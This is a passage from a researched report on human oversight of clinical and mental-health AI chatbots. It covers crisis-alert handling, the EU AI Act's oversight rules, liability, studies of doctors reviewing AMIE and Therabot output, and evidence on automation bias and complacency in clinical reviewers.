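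Sona's users were more positive. In interviews with seven people who had triggered alerts, several said that a call from a real clinician reassured them or made them trust the app more. Several were also surprised by the call, including some who remembered the app's warning that someone might phone. One disliked giving an emergency contact's number to a stranger on the phone. All seven had agreed to a paid interview, so people who resented the calls are probably missing from the sample. The interviewees suggested putting the warning on a separate sign-up page, in plain words and outside the terms of service. This is sensible and easy to add, and the same page could collect the emergency contact and ask whether the user prefers calls or texts.

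### Pausing, restoring and ending access

Services differ on whether the AI keeps talking after an alert. Grow Therapy's software pauses the conversation, and the treating therapist decides whether to restore access. Therapists can also switch the tool off for one client or all of them. Therabot, a research chatbot described by CrisisTalk, keeps the conversation open and shows a flashing button that connects to crisis lines and emergency services, while a member of the care team calls or texts.

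A pause prevents the AI from making things worse, but it also takes away what the user had chosen to talk to. In *From Needs Assessment to Pre-Trial Specification*, a study in which depressed patients and clinicians in Hong Kong helped design a chatbot, clinicians accepted the need for safety cut-offs but criticised them as abrupt. A human clinician, by contrast, can stay with a distressed person while arranging help. A user who is cut off can also turn to an unsupervised general chatbot. Scult and colleagues acknowledge this risk but say that, in their experience, clients see the benefit of a supervised tool.

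Nobody has compared the two approaches in a trial. Until someone does, a service could stop coaching the user and limit the conversation to keeping them company, asking about immediate safety and offering to connect a call.

Whoever can restore access also has to be available. If only the therapist can lift a pause, a false alarm on Saturday night may leave the client without the tool until Monday. A duty clinician should be able to speak to the client and lift the pause after a fixed time, while the therapist decides whether the tool suits the client at all. Someone also needs the authority to withdraw the whole service, because a therapist can protect only their own clients from a faulty update.

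### What the rules require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. According to the summary in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* also requires that they be able to disregard, override or reverse an output, and stop the system so that it halts "in a safe state". A separate article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it.

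A suicidal person may still be in danger after a mental health chatbot stops replying, whereas a machine tool is usually safe once it stops moving. For a chatbot, a reasonable reading of "safe state" is therefore that the stop procedure should include a handover.

These duties do not apply yet. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the Act's listed high-risk uses, such as employment and access to essential services. For AI built into regulated products, including medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A chatbot that treats depression could fall into the medical device group, but a wellness-coaching chatbot with no stated medical purpose may fall into neither, even if the same people use it. The medical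 device rules may also change before the 2028 date, since the law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission proposed in December 2025 to make them the main framework for AI in such devices.

American rules differ by state. Illinois, Nevada and Utah have passed laws that restrict or ban AI chatbots in mental health care, and Scult and colleagues expected New York to follow with stricter laws. Glasner and colleagues cite California's 2025 law on companion chatbots as an early state framework for crisis response. A company with users across the country therefore has to know where each user lives, to follow the law and to send help to the right place.

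The American Psychological Association's 2025 guidance calls for substantive oversight by clinicians and describes general-purpose chatbots as unpredictable in a crisis. As professional advice, it does not bind technology companies, though a court could use it as evidence of what a careful psychologist would do. There is also no agreed technical standard. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of published studies, found that some chatbots only listed outside resources and some had no way to identify a crisis.

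### Liability without meeting the patient

In the United States, a patient who sues for malpractice usually has to show that the clinician owed them a duty of care, which normally comes from a treatment relationship. A psychiatric consultant who advises a family doctor has some protection, because the doctor knows the patient and decides whether to follow the advice. That protection is incomplete, and the AIMS Center refers its consultants to a guide on liability and a sample disclaimer. Clinicians can also transfer responsibility by agreement. In Collabri Flex, family doctors could hand responsibility for treatment, except for drugs and physical health, to the psychiatrist as long as they approved the plan.

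When a clinician supervises an AI service, there is often no other doctor between them and the user. If they receive alerts by name, can read the conversations and can stop the service, they look much more like a treating clinician than an adviser, even if they have never met the user. *How to Establish Oversight for Clinician-Facing Mental Health AI Tools*, a guide for clinicians, says that AI can inform care but cannot bear responsibility for it, so clinicians remain accountable. It also warns of negligent delegation, which broadly means giving a task to a person or tool unfit to do it, or failing to supervise the work properly. The guide covers tools that clinicians use themselves, and it notes that liability standards vary between places and settings.

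An alert might reach a therapist's portal at 2 a.m. on Sunday and go unread until Monday. Whether the therapist is at fault would probably depend on whether they had agreed to cover nights, what the company had told the client about monitoring, and what another careful therapist would have done. A company that advertises human oversight but doesn't staff it at night creates a problem for itself as well as the therapist, because the client may have relied on that promise.

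### Blame without control

Critics of human oversight object that a named supervisor may be there mainly to take the blame. The company chooses the model, the alarm threshold and the staffing, while the clinician just gets access to the system and too many alerts. If someone dies, there is a record that the clinician was warned. An expert quoted by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that people stop worrying about an AI system once a human is overseeing it. The EU AI Act may add to the problem. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier argue that the Act divides responsibility for overtrust unevenly between the company that builds a system and the organisation that uses it, and that this division doesn't match the causes of overtrust.

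The objection is right about many arrangements, but it supports giving supervisors real power more than it supports removing them. Without a named person responsible, an alert can sit in a shared channel while everyone assumes a colleague is handling it. Sona's clinicians claimed cases under their own names and could then call, text, contact a relative or ask for a welfare check. This gave them some control over what happened next, although they could not make anyone answer the phone.

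A contract can divide responsibility along the same lines. The company would answer for the alert threshold, for alerts that fail to arrive and for hours when nobody is on duty, while the clinician would answer for what they did after taking a case. To apply this division after a death, the service needs a record of when the alert arrived, who was on duty, how many other alerts they had and what they could see and do. If the record shows that no competent person could have helped under those conditions, whoever designed the role is at fault.

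## Human approval of each AI output

In principle, approval before release gives a supervisor the most control, but its effect on patient safety depends on what the supervisor notices and changes before signing. The fullest test so far is of g-AMIE, Google's experimental system, and the results give reason to doubt that a doctor's review improves an AI's work.

### How g-AMIE works

The "g" in g-AMIE stands for guardrails, because this version of the AMIE chatbot must not give the patient a diagnosis or personal advice about treatment. Vedadi and colleagues split the work between several AI agents. One interviews the patient, first with broad questions and then with ones that help it choose between diagnoses. Another checks each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites any that contains medical advice. At the end of the interview, the system summarises the patient's answers and asks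 the patient to correct the summary.

A third agent then writes a note for the supervising doctor and drafts a message to the patient. The note has the four parts doctors commonly use: what the patient reports, any measurements or examination findings, the likely diagnoses, and the plan. The doctor sees the full transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. After making any edits, the doctor approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation. The interview is over by then, so doctors can do this when they have time.

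The researchers tested the arrangement on 60 invented cases. Actors played each patient three times, once with g-AMIE, once with an early-career doctor, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians followed the same rules as the AI, which meant typing their questions, holding back their advice, and writing a note and a message. Twenty doctors with more experience then supervised the cases without knowing who had done the interview. The researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent doctors rated the work before and after the supervisors' edits.

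| Share of the 60 cases | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interview gave no personal medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Correct diagnosis listed first (automated grading) | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Supervisor accepted the message, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Supervisor's edits did not improve the diagnosis | 93.3% | 83.3% | 80.0% |
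| Supervisor's final decision rated appropriate | 50.0% | 28.3% | 40.0% |

Supervising a g-AMIE case took a doctor about 40% less time than a full consultation took doctors in an earlier study. Those doctors consulted by typing, so the saving over an ordinary spoken visit is unknown. Even if the 40% saving held in practice, a doctor could supervise only about five patients in the time it takes to see three. Supervising g-AMIE also took slightly longer than supervising the human clinicians, probably because its notes were much longer.

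### What the doctors' edits did

In 13 of g-AMIE's 60 cases (21.7%), the supervisor's edits made the diagnosis worse. They improved it in four and made no difference in the other 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen about one time in 20. The result is therefore only modest evidence that the edits did harm, but stronger evidence that they did little good.

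The high acceptance rate doesn't show that supervisors edited the messages properly either. They accepted 93.3% of the messages, but the independent doctors thought that 43.3% of cases had not received the right edits. A service's approval rate measures how willing its clinicians are to sign off on the AI's work.

This result does not show that review is useless, for several reasons. An excellent diagnosis can only stay the same or get worse, which Vedadi and colleagues suggest may explain part of the result. Many edits added a safety warning or sent the patient for more urgent care, and the ratings may not have captured the value of these edits. Supervisors also improved g-AMIE's follow-up plans, though they tended to make its choice of tests worse. They had no training in the task and could not phone the patient with a question, which several wanted to do.

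The study was also far too small to show whether review prevents rare disasters. Review that prevented one death in every 1,000 cases could be well worth having, but a study of 60 cases would almost certainly miss that benefit. All the researchers work for Google's parent company, which has a product to promote, but that gave them little reason to exaggerate how often doctors worsened or failed to improve its output.

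The results for the human clinicians suggest that review helps more when the first attempt is worse. The same supervisors improved the diagnosis in 12 of the early-career doctors' cases and 10 of the nurse practitioners' and physician assistants' cases, compared with 4 of g-AMIE's. In collaborative care, the psychiatric consultant usually knows much more about medication than the care manager does, so the consultant can correct the care manager's mistakes. An AI system may know as much as its supervisor about the general problem. The supervisor's advantage is then knowing the patient, the local services or something the AI could not observe.

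### AMIE with real patients

A later version of AMIE has interviewed real patients. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, recruited 100 adults who had booked urgent care appointments at a large Boston practice. This version was allowed to tell patients about possible diagnoses, as topics to discuss with their doctor. Nobody approved its messages, but a doctor watched each conversation live through screen sharing and could stop it if the patient was at risk of harm, became very distressed or asked to end it.

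The doctors stopped none of the 100 conversations, though the true rate of stops could still be as high as 3%. They spoke to the patient on three occasions, to rule out a possible emergency, to explain when to seek urgent help, and to correct AMIE's error in treating a past operation as upcoming. The clinic had also screened out patients who needed emergency care, and the researchers excluded anyone whose main complaint was about mental health, because AMIE had not been tested on psychiatric problems. One such patient was still enrolled, having booked for a different reason, and left the study when the mental health complaint emerged in the conversation.

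Live supervision also limited who could take part. Patients needed a laptop or desktop computer to share their screen, and about 7% of those who enrolled could not finish because of device problems. A mental health service that required the same setup would exclude people who have only a phone.

The transcript and an AI-written summary then went to the doctor due to see the patient. In 16 of the 60 surveys they completed, doctors said they had not had a chance to read either one. The files arrived by email, separately from the clinic's medical records, and better software might fix that. But these doctors had agreed to be in the study and were about to meet the patient. If they had needed to approve each file before the visit, some patients would have waited, or some doctors would have approved files without reading them.

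Neither study compares patients whose AI output had a doctor's approval with patients whose output did not. Schaekermann and Chen (2026), in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*, announced a larger trial with the American provider Included Health. The trial will compare AI with standard practice for real patients, and a later Google Research post, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations*, describes it as under way. It may show whether the whole arrangement works, but researchers would have to vary the approval step by itself to find out what that step contributes.

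### Reading every message in the Therabot trial

In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use Dartmouth College's Therabot or join a waiting list. After four weeks, PHQ-9 scores had fallen by 6.1 points in the Therabot group and 2.6 points in the waiting-list group, according to Psychiatric News' *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (2025).

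Staff monitored all of Therabot's replies, but users did not have to wait for approval. Staff contacted users 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate replies from Therabot, such as medical advice.

Users sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 26,000 in total. If Therabot replied once to each message, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That count includes only the replies that staff noticed and thought worth correcting. Approval before release would have kept those 13 replies from reaching anyone, but would have delayed all the others. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that use of Therabot rose at times such as the middle of the night, when the delay would be longest.

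In the 15 safety contacts, the user needed a person regardless of how well Therabot had replied. A crisis detector and an on-call clinician could provide that without anyone approving replies.

Every user in the Therabot group had this monitoring, so the trial is evidence only for a supervised chatbot. Michael Heinz, the psychiatrist who led the trial, told Dartmouth that no generative AI is ready to work by itself in mental health, and that staff must be able to step in immediately. Valley News (2026) reported in August that Therabot was still available only in approved research studies.

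The French company Alan takes an intermediate approach with Mo, its general medical chatbot. As Vedadi and colleagues describe it, a doctor must rate every reply within 15 minutes and can edit replies or take over the conversation. When the conversation ends, the doctor reviews the whole transcript and writes a summary for the patient. This limits how long a bad reply can go uncorrected, but the service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors can keep up with.

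### Planted errors in draft replies

Neither g-AMIE's supervisors nor Therabot's staff faced a set of known errors, so nobody can calculate what share they missed. Biro and colleagues measured this in a 2025 simulation, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes. Twenty primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages and could edit each one before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained serious errors:

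- a misspelt drug name
- out-of-date advice about COVID-19 vaccination
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug

In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies, including four with errors. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one doctor corrected all four. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only five noticed the problem with the reply about a sick child. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts and 75% thought they were safe to use.

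Between 35% and 45% of the 20 doctors sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors must have edited each faulty draft and left the error in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that a reviewer checked the content, because someone can soften the greeting or cut a paragraph and still send a parent the wrong advice about a child who needs hospital care.

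This was a small simulation, and the doctors knew that no real patient would receive their replies. It also had no comparison group of doctors who wrote their own replies from scratch, some of whom would have missed the blood clot too. The results show that approval let most of these errors through, but not whether the patients would have been safer without the AI. Experienced doctors miss such errors partly because they tend to check less when a system is usually right.

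Doctors in real clinics are choosier about the drafts than the simulation might suggest. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that clinicians in several American health systems used 12% to 20% of drafts when the tool was first introduced. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that health professionals in New York used 19.4%. The New York system also drafted replies to the many messages that needed none, which gave staff more to look at.

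These clinicians could ignore a draft and write their own reply, which is a useful safeguard but uses up the time that the drafts were meant to save. In one trial that Hu and colleagues review, doctors with access to AI drafts spent longer reading, took no less time to reply and wrote longer messages. In another health system, drafts saved no time but clinicians reported less exhaustion. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) draws on 146,000 conversations between patients and doctors, and its main point is that errors in AI output can slow doctors down.

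The stakes are high enough to justify some kind of check. Hu and colleagues cite a study of 100 invented messages from cancer patients in which doctors judged that about 7% of the AI's drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death. That study used GPT-4, which is several generations old, so the figure is weak evidence of current error rates. But the study also found that replies doctors wrote with AI help were longer than those they wrote alone and more consistent with one another. A doctor who starts from a draft is likely to keep some of its content and emphasis and to repeat its omissions.

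### Transcript or summary

A supervisor who approves an AI's work can read the conversation, the AI's summary of it, or both. Summaries are quicker to read, which makes them tempting for any service with more than a few users, but a supervisor who relies on them risks judging the AI by its own account of what happened.

In one of the g-AMIE cases, the patient reported pain in the upper right of the abdomen. The AI's note left this out, then listed the absence of such pain as a reason an inflamed gallbladder was less likely. A doctor who read only the note would have found the reasoning sound. Vedadi and colleagues found invented or misremembered details in 12.5% of g-AMIE's notes, a rate similar to the human clinicians'. They also found that supervisors consistently corrected such details, which was possible because the transcript was on the same screen.

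Mental health conversations are probably harder to summarise safely, because the important sentence may not look like a symptom. Suppose a user tells an AI coach, "I've finally sorted everything out. My sister is taking the dog." The coach congratulates the user on getting organised, and its summary reads, "User reports progress with household tasks." A clinician who saw the original words might ask why the dog needed a new home. A clinician who read only the summary could not spot the error, because the same misunderstanding shaped both the reply and the summary.

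Psychiatric consultants in collaborative care also work from someone else's account, but they can check it against the patient's own PHQ-9 answers and ask the care manager how the patient sounded. An AI service can allow the first check by showing the user's questionnaire answers next to the AI's note. It can partly replace the second by linking each statement in the note to the words it came from, though the links won't show what the note omits.

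Another option is to show the supervisor unedited excerpts. In the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection, the computer scientist Eric Horvitz describes chatbots that work between therapy sessions and either flag excerpts or write summaries for the therapist. Excerpts are safer because they contain the user's own words and a detector separate from the chatbot can select them. If the output concerns a risk of suicide or a change in treatment, the supervisor should have the whole recent conversation and time to read it.

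g-AMIE's habit of asking patients to confirm its summary is a cheap extra check, and patients may well catch a wrong date or drug. It is less useful when the patient is hiding something or does not recognise a delusion as one.

An AI's reasoning or stated confidence may not help doctors identify the doubtful cases that need most attention. Brodeur and colleagues found that AMIE's confidence rose as conversations went on but was unrelated to whether its diagnosis was right. They also withheld its reasoning from the doctors, mainly because it was too long to read before a visit. A supervisor who checks the AI's confident cases less carefully could miss its worst mistakes.

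### Whether a human must approve everything

People who say that AI needs "a human in the loop" may mean that a clinician should approve each output, watch for trouble, or simply be responsible for the service. Much of the disagreement comes from confusing these meanings.

Vedadi and colleagues take the strictest position on individual diagnoses and treatment plans. They argue that a doctor should authorise each one because these are regulated decisions for which a licensed professional must remain accountable. Approval also gives the patient a person to question or complain to, and lets a clinician add information that was unavailable to the AI. These advantages hold even if the doctor is no better at diagnosis than the AI.

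The psychiatrist Arthur Kleinman writes in the American Academy of Arts and Sciences collection that a human must always be in the loop and that AI should never operate independently of clinical judgement. His main reason is that AI has not been shown to be able to evaluate its own workings without bias, so outside experts have to assess the results. This is a strong argument for outside checks, but it does not establish that a clinician should approve each reply, because experts could instead follow up patients or read a sample of conversations.

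Nicholas Jacobson, the psychologist who runs the laboratory behind Therabot, also wants a human involved until there is enough evidence of safety. He thinks the amount of supervision should depend on that evidence, and that no generative AI can yet safely treat diagnosed mental illness by itself. Although he firmly supports human oversight, his own trial relied on monitoring and quick correction rather than approval of each output before release.

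Others in the collection reject a universal rule. The law professor Hank Greely would put the burden of proof on the companies, but would drop the requirement for any use where AI alone proved at least as good. He adds that AI might sometimes work better "when no potentially interfering humans are in the loop". The psychologist Robert Levenson points out that humans tire and lose concentration, and wants to compare the rate of terrible outcomes under AI with the rate under human therapists. The psychiatrist Daniel Barron would vary supervision by task, with little for booking appointments and a great deal for a definitive diagnosis. Scult and colleagues' case for oversight by exception is also an argument against a universal rule.

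Greely's suggestion can sound glib, but simple arithmetic shows how it could come true. Suppose a share *p* of the AI's drafts contain a serious error. A reviewer catches a share *c* of these, and introduces an equally serious error into a share *s* of the good drafts. Review reduces the number of serious errors only if

*p* × *c* > (1 − *p*) × *s*

In Biro and colleagues' simulation, 22% of drafts had errors and doctors caught about a third of them. At those rates, review does more good than harm as long as doctors spoil fewer than about 9% of the good drafts. If only 2% of drafts have errors and doctors still catch a third, that limit falls to 0.7%. At an error rate of 0.2%, it falls to about 0.07%, or one good draft in 1,500. As the AI improves, reviewers must therefore spoil far fewer good drafts to avoid doing net harm, and they may also catch a smaller share of errors when errors are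 rare.

The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which favours the critics of approval. A reviewer who makes ten plans slightly less tidy but stops one overdose has done more good than harm. Still, the calculation is a reason to ask reviewers to concentrate on a few dangerous possibilities and leave acceptable wording alone. Before signing a treatment plan, a supervisor might check the transcript for risks that the note omits, check that the plan fits the patient's history, and decide whether somebody should speak to the patient first.

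On this evidence, approval before release is worthwhile for outputs that are infrequent, can wait and would be hard to undo, such as a first prescription, a move to a lower level of care or a decision to close someone's case. The clinician may also know something in these cases that the AI does not. An AI coach's ordinary replies are frequent and cannot wait, and after 260 messages from each user, a clinician's signature would probably be little evidence of careful review. Clinicians can still approve some of the coach's wording in advance, such as what it tells a user in crisis, which gives them time to think about it without keeping anyone waiting.

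## Automation complacency in clinical reviewers

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less because it usually works. A clinician who has just approved 500 sound drafts has good reason to expect the next one to be sound, and checking it takes time. As the AI improves, reviewers find errors less often. Checking less is sensible most of the time, which makes the habit hard to break, but a reviewer who has stopped expecting errors is more likely to miss the few that remain.

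Scult and colleagues argue against reviewing every AI conversation largely because of automation complacency. They cite research showing that even highly motivated people struggle to watch for rare events for more than half an hour. That research concerns attention that fades over time, but people also miss things simply because they are rare, and they check automation less when they have other work to do. A rest break might restore a tired reviewer's attention, but errors would still be easy to miss because they are rare.

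### Long watches, rare targets and competing work

During the Second World War, radar operators on British aircraft searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines. Although they were well trained and highly motivated, they missed more the longer they had been on watch. According to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, the psychologist Norman Mackworth was commissioned in 1943 to find out why. He had people watch a pointer move round a clock-like dial for two hours and report when it occasionally took a double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the alertness of tank crews, reports that Mackworth's participants' accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and more slowly after that.

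A radar operator who looks away can miss a blip for good, so Mackworth's results apply best to live monitoring, such as when doctors watched AMIE's conversations with patients. The results are weaker evidence against having clinicians read stored conversations, because clinicians can take a break and return to the text.

Rarity is a bigger problem for those readers. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target, with no time limit. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* reports that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when one in 10 did, and 30% when one in 100 did.

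The same thing seems to happen to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the normal workload of a Boston hospital over nine months. The 14 radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a planted case. Cancer was present in about 1% of the mammograms they read in this period, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 cases in a single session, knowing it was a study. Half the cases now had cancer, and they missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the practice had missed.

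A clinic and a laboratory differ in more than the number of cancers, so the rarity of cancer may not explain the whole gap. But if anything, the radiologists should have tried harder in the clinic, because they thought the patients there were real.

In a 1993 flight simulation by Raja Parasuraman and colleagues, participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. They often failed to notice when a consistently reliable system missed a fault, but noticed most such failures when watching the gauges was their only job. Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed this research in 2010 and concluded that complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, and that it affects experts as well as novices. A therapist who checks an AI coach's alerts between clients faces similar competing demands.

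### The same reviewer at two error rates

A reviewer can miss a larger share of errors as an AI improves without being tired, distracted or any less skilled. Suppose a reviewer forms an impression of how suspicious each AI draft looks. Sound drafts score 0 on average and faulty ones score 3, and both vary around those averages with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer queries any draft above a threshold, and regards missing an error as ten times as bad as querying a sound draft. If a share *p* of drafts are faulty, the threshold that does the least total harm is

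1.5 + ⅓ × ln[(1 − *p*) / 10*p*]

The threshold rises as errors become rarer, because a draft that looks slightly odd is then more likely to be a sound draft that happens to look odd. For 10,000 drafts, it gives these results:

| Share of drafts that are faulty | Threshold | Errors caught | Errors missed | Sound drafts queried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.46 | 938 of 1,000 (94%) | 62 | about 640 |
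| 0.1% | 3.03 | 5 of 10 (49%) | 5 | about 12 |

Patients are much safer with the better AI, since five errors reach them instead of 62. But the reviewer now catches only half of the errors, down from nearly all. With the old threshold, the reviewer would catch four or five more errors per 10,000 drafts but would also query about 700 more sound drafts.

To keep catching 94% of errors at the lower error rate, the reviewer would have to treat a missed error as about 1,100 times as bad as a needless query. That weighting may be right if the error is a failure to notice a suicidal user, and absurd if it is an awkward sentence. A service that wants its reviewers to stay suspicious has to tell them which errors justify it and accept the resulting false alarms.

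Real reviewers tend to move in this direction, even though they don't calculate a threshold. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) describes a Swedish study in which radiologists reread 758 old screening mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. They found 81% of the cancers and cleared 67% of the healthy women. Other radiologists, who first read the images in ordinary screening, had found 61% of the cancers and cleared 98% of the healthy women.

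### When the AI is wrong

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or relying on its lack of a warning, despite evidence that the machine is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort mammograms into standard categories of suspicion for cancer with the help of what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

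| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures are startling, but they compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. The AI presumably contributed to some of the correct answers in the middle column. The system was also wrong far more often than a product in clinical use would be, and no patient was at risk.

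Experience seems to help readers resist AI errors on other images too. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in an artery. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the wrongly marked scans as normal without AI and 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times.

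Reviewers can also be misled when the AI flags nothing. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but it is directly relevant to oversight by exception, in which a clinician may assume an unflagged conversation is safe.

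### Faulty advice from language models

A supervisor of an AI coach reads text, so experiments with language models are closer to the job than experiments with images. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted serious errors in the advice on three cases.

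Doctors given sound AI advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those given faulty advice in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points (8.3 to 19.7) averaged over all six cases. If the faulty advice did not affect scores on the other three cases, it lowered scores on the cases where it appeared by about 28 points. The advice was optional, and about 70% of the doctors in each group consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

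The same AI system can give both helpful and harmful advice. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI led them to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 right ones.

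Whether doctors deferred to the AI was closely linked to how they judged its sources. When the AI was wrong and the doctor had been right, doctors kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only eight of 23 if they thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomise how convincing the sources looked, so the cases with convincing sources may also have been harder. The pattern is still a concern because a busy reviewer would look for a plausible citation before signing.

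Doctors don't always defer to an AI that is wrong. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a 2026 experiment led by Orson Xu, in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to family doctors, judged skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. When the AI was wrong, its explanations cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%. The family doctors' accuracy held steady, while medical students deferred to the AI more than the doctors did. The doctors in Xu's study may have done better than those in Qazi's because they could check the explanation against a picture, while Qazi's had only a written case, but neither study tests this.

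A reviewer can also understand a case correctly and still act on an AI's wrong estimate. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists received wrong estimates of cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A service that tests its reviewers should therefore check their management decisions as well as their descriptions of cases.

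Reviewers can be complacent about human advice too. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. A confident care manager can mislead a psychiatric consultant in the same way.

### Loss of skill and alert fatigue

Supervisors who rely on AI for long enough may get worse at working without it. The main evidence comes from four Polish centres that used AI to help find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Sánchez describes how Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and after the centres introduced it. The 19 experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

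A fall of six points in a few months is large, but the study was not randomised. The patients may have changed, and once AI was available, endoscopists may have chosen different kinds of cases to do without it. The study also does not show whether the loss lasts. A mental health clinician who reads AI summaries all week might similarly become less able to assess a suicidal person on the phone. Supervisors would be wise to keep seeing some patients themselves, although nobody has shown that this preserves the skills they need for oversight.

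A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts in electronic prescribing systems. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the doctor already knew about the interaction or the patient had taken both drugs safely for years. But doctors who get used to dismissing alerts can easily dismiss an important one, a problem known as alert fatigue.

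Clinicians can learn little about an alert system's accuracy from the alerts themselves. The Epic Sepsis Model warns staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals installed it before anyone outside the company had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that about 88% of its alerts were false and that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Staff saw the alerts one patient at a time, as Sánchez points out, and could not have noticed either figure unless someone added up the results for them.

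### Where AI helped reviewers

The best trials of AI assistance are more encouraging than the experiments with planted errors. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to have their mammograms read with AI support or by the usual two radiologists. Sánchez reports that AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0, and cut the reading workload by 44%. Slightly fewer cancers surfaced before the next screening in the AI group, 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If radiologists using AI had become complacent and missed more cancers, that rate should have been higher than in the other group.

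In a trial of 685 colonoscopies, AI raised the share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. This is compatible with the Polish result, since an endoscopist could find more adenomas with AI and fewer without it. Neither this trial nor MASAI measured deaths from cancer.

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised crossover trial in which pathologists read slides with and without AI. The AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings. Accuracy got worse with AI in 32 readings (0.6%), and only 12 of those met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting the AI's error. Reviewers have far fewer chances to be misled by an AI that is wrong 2% of the time than by one that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases.

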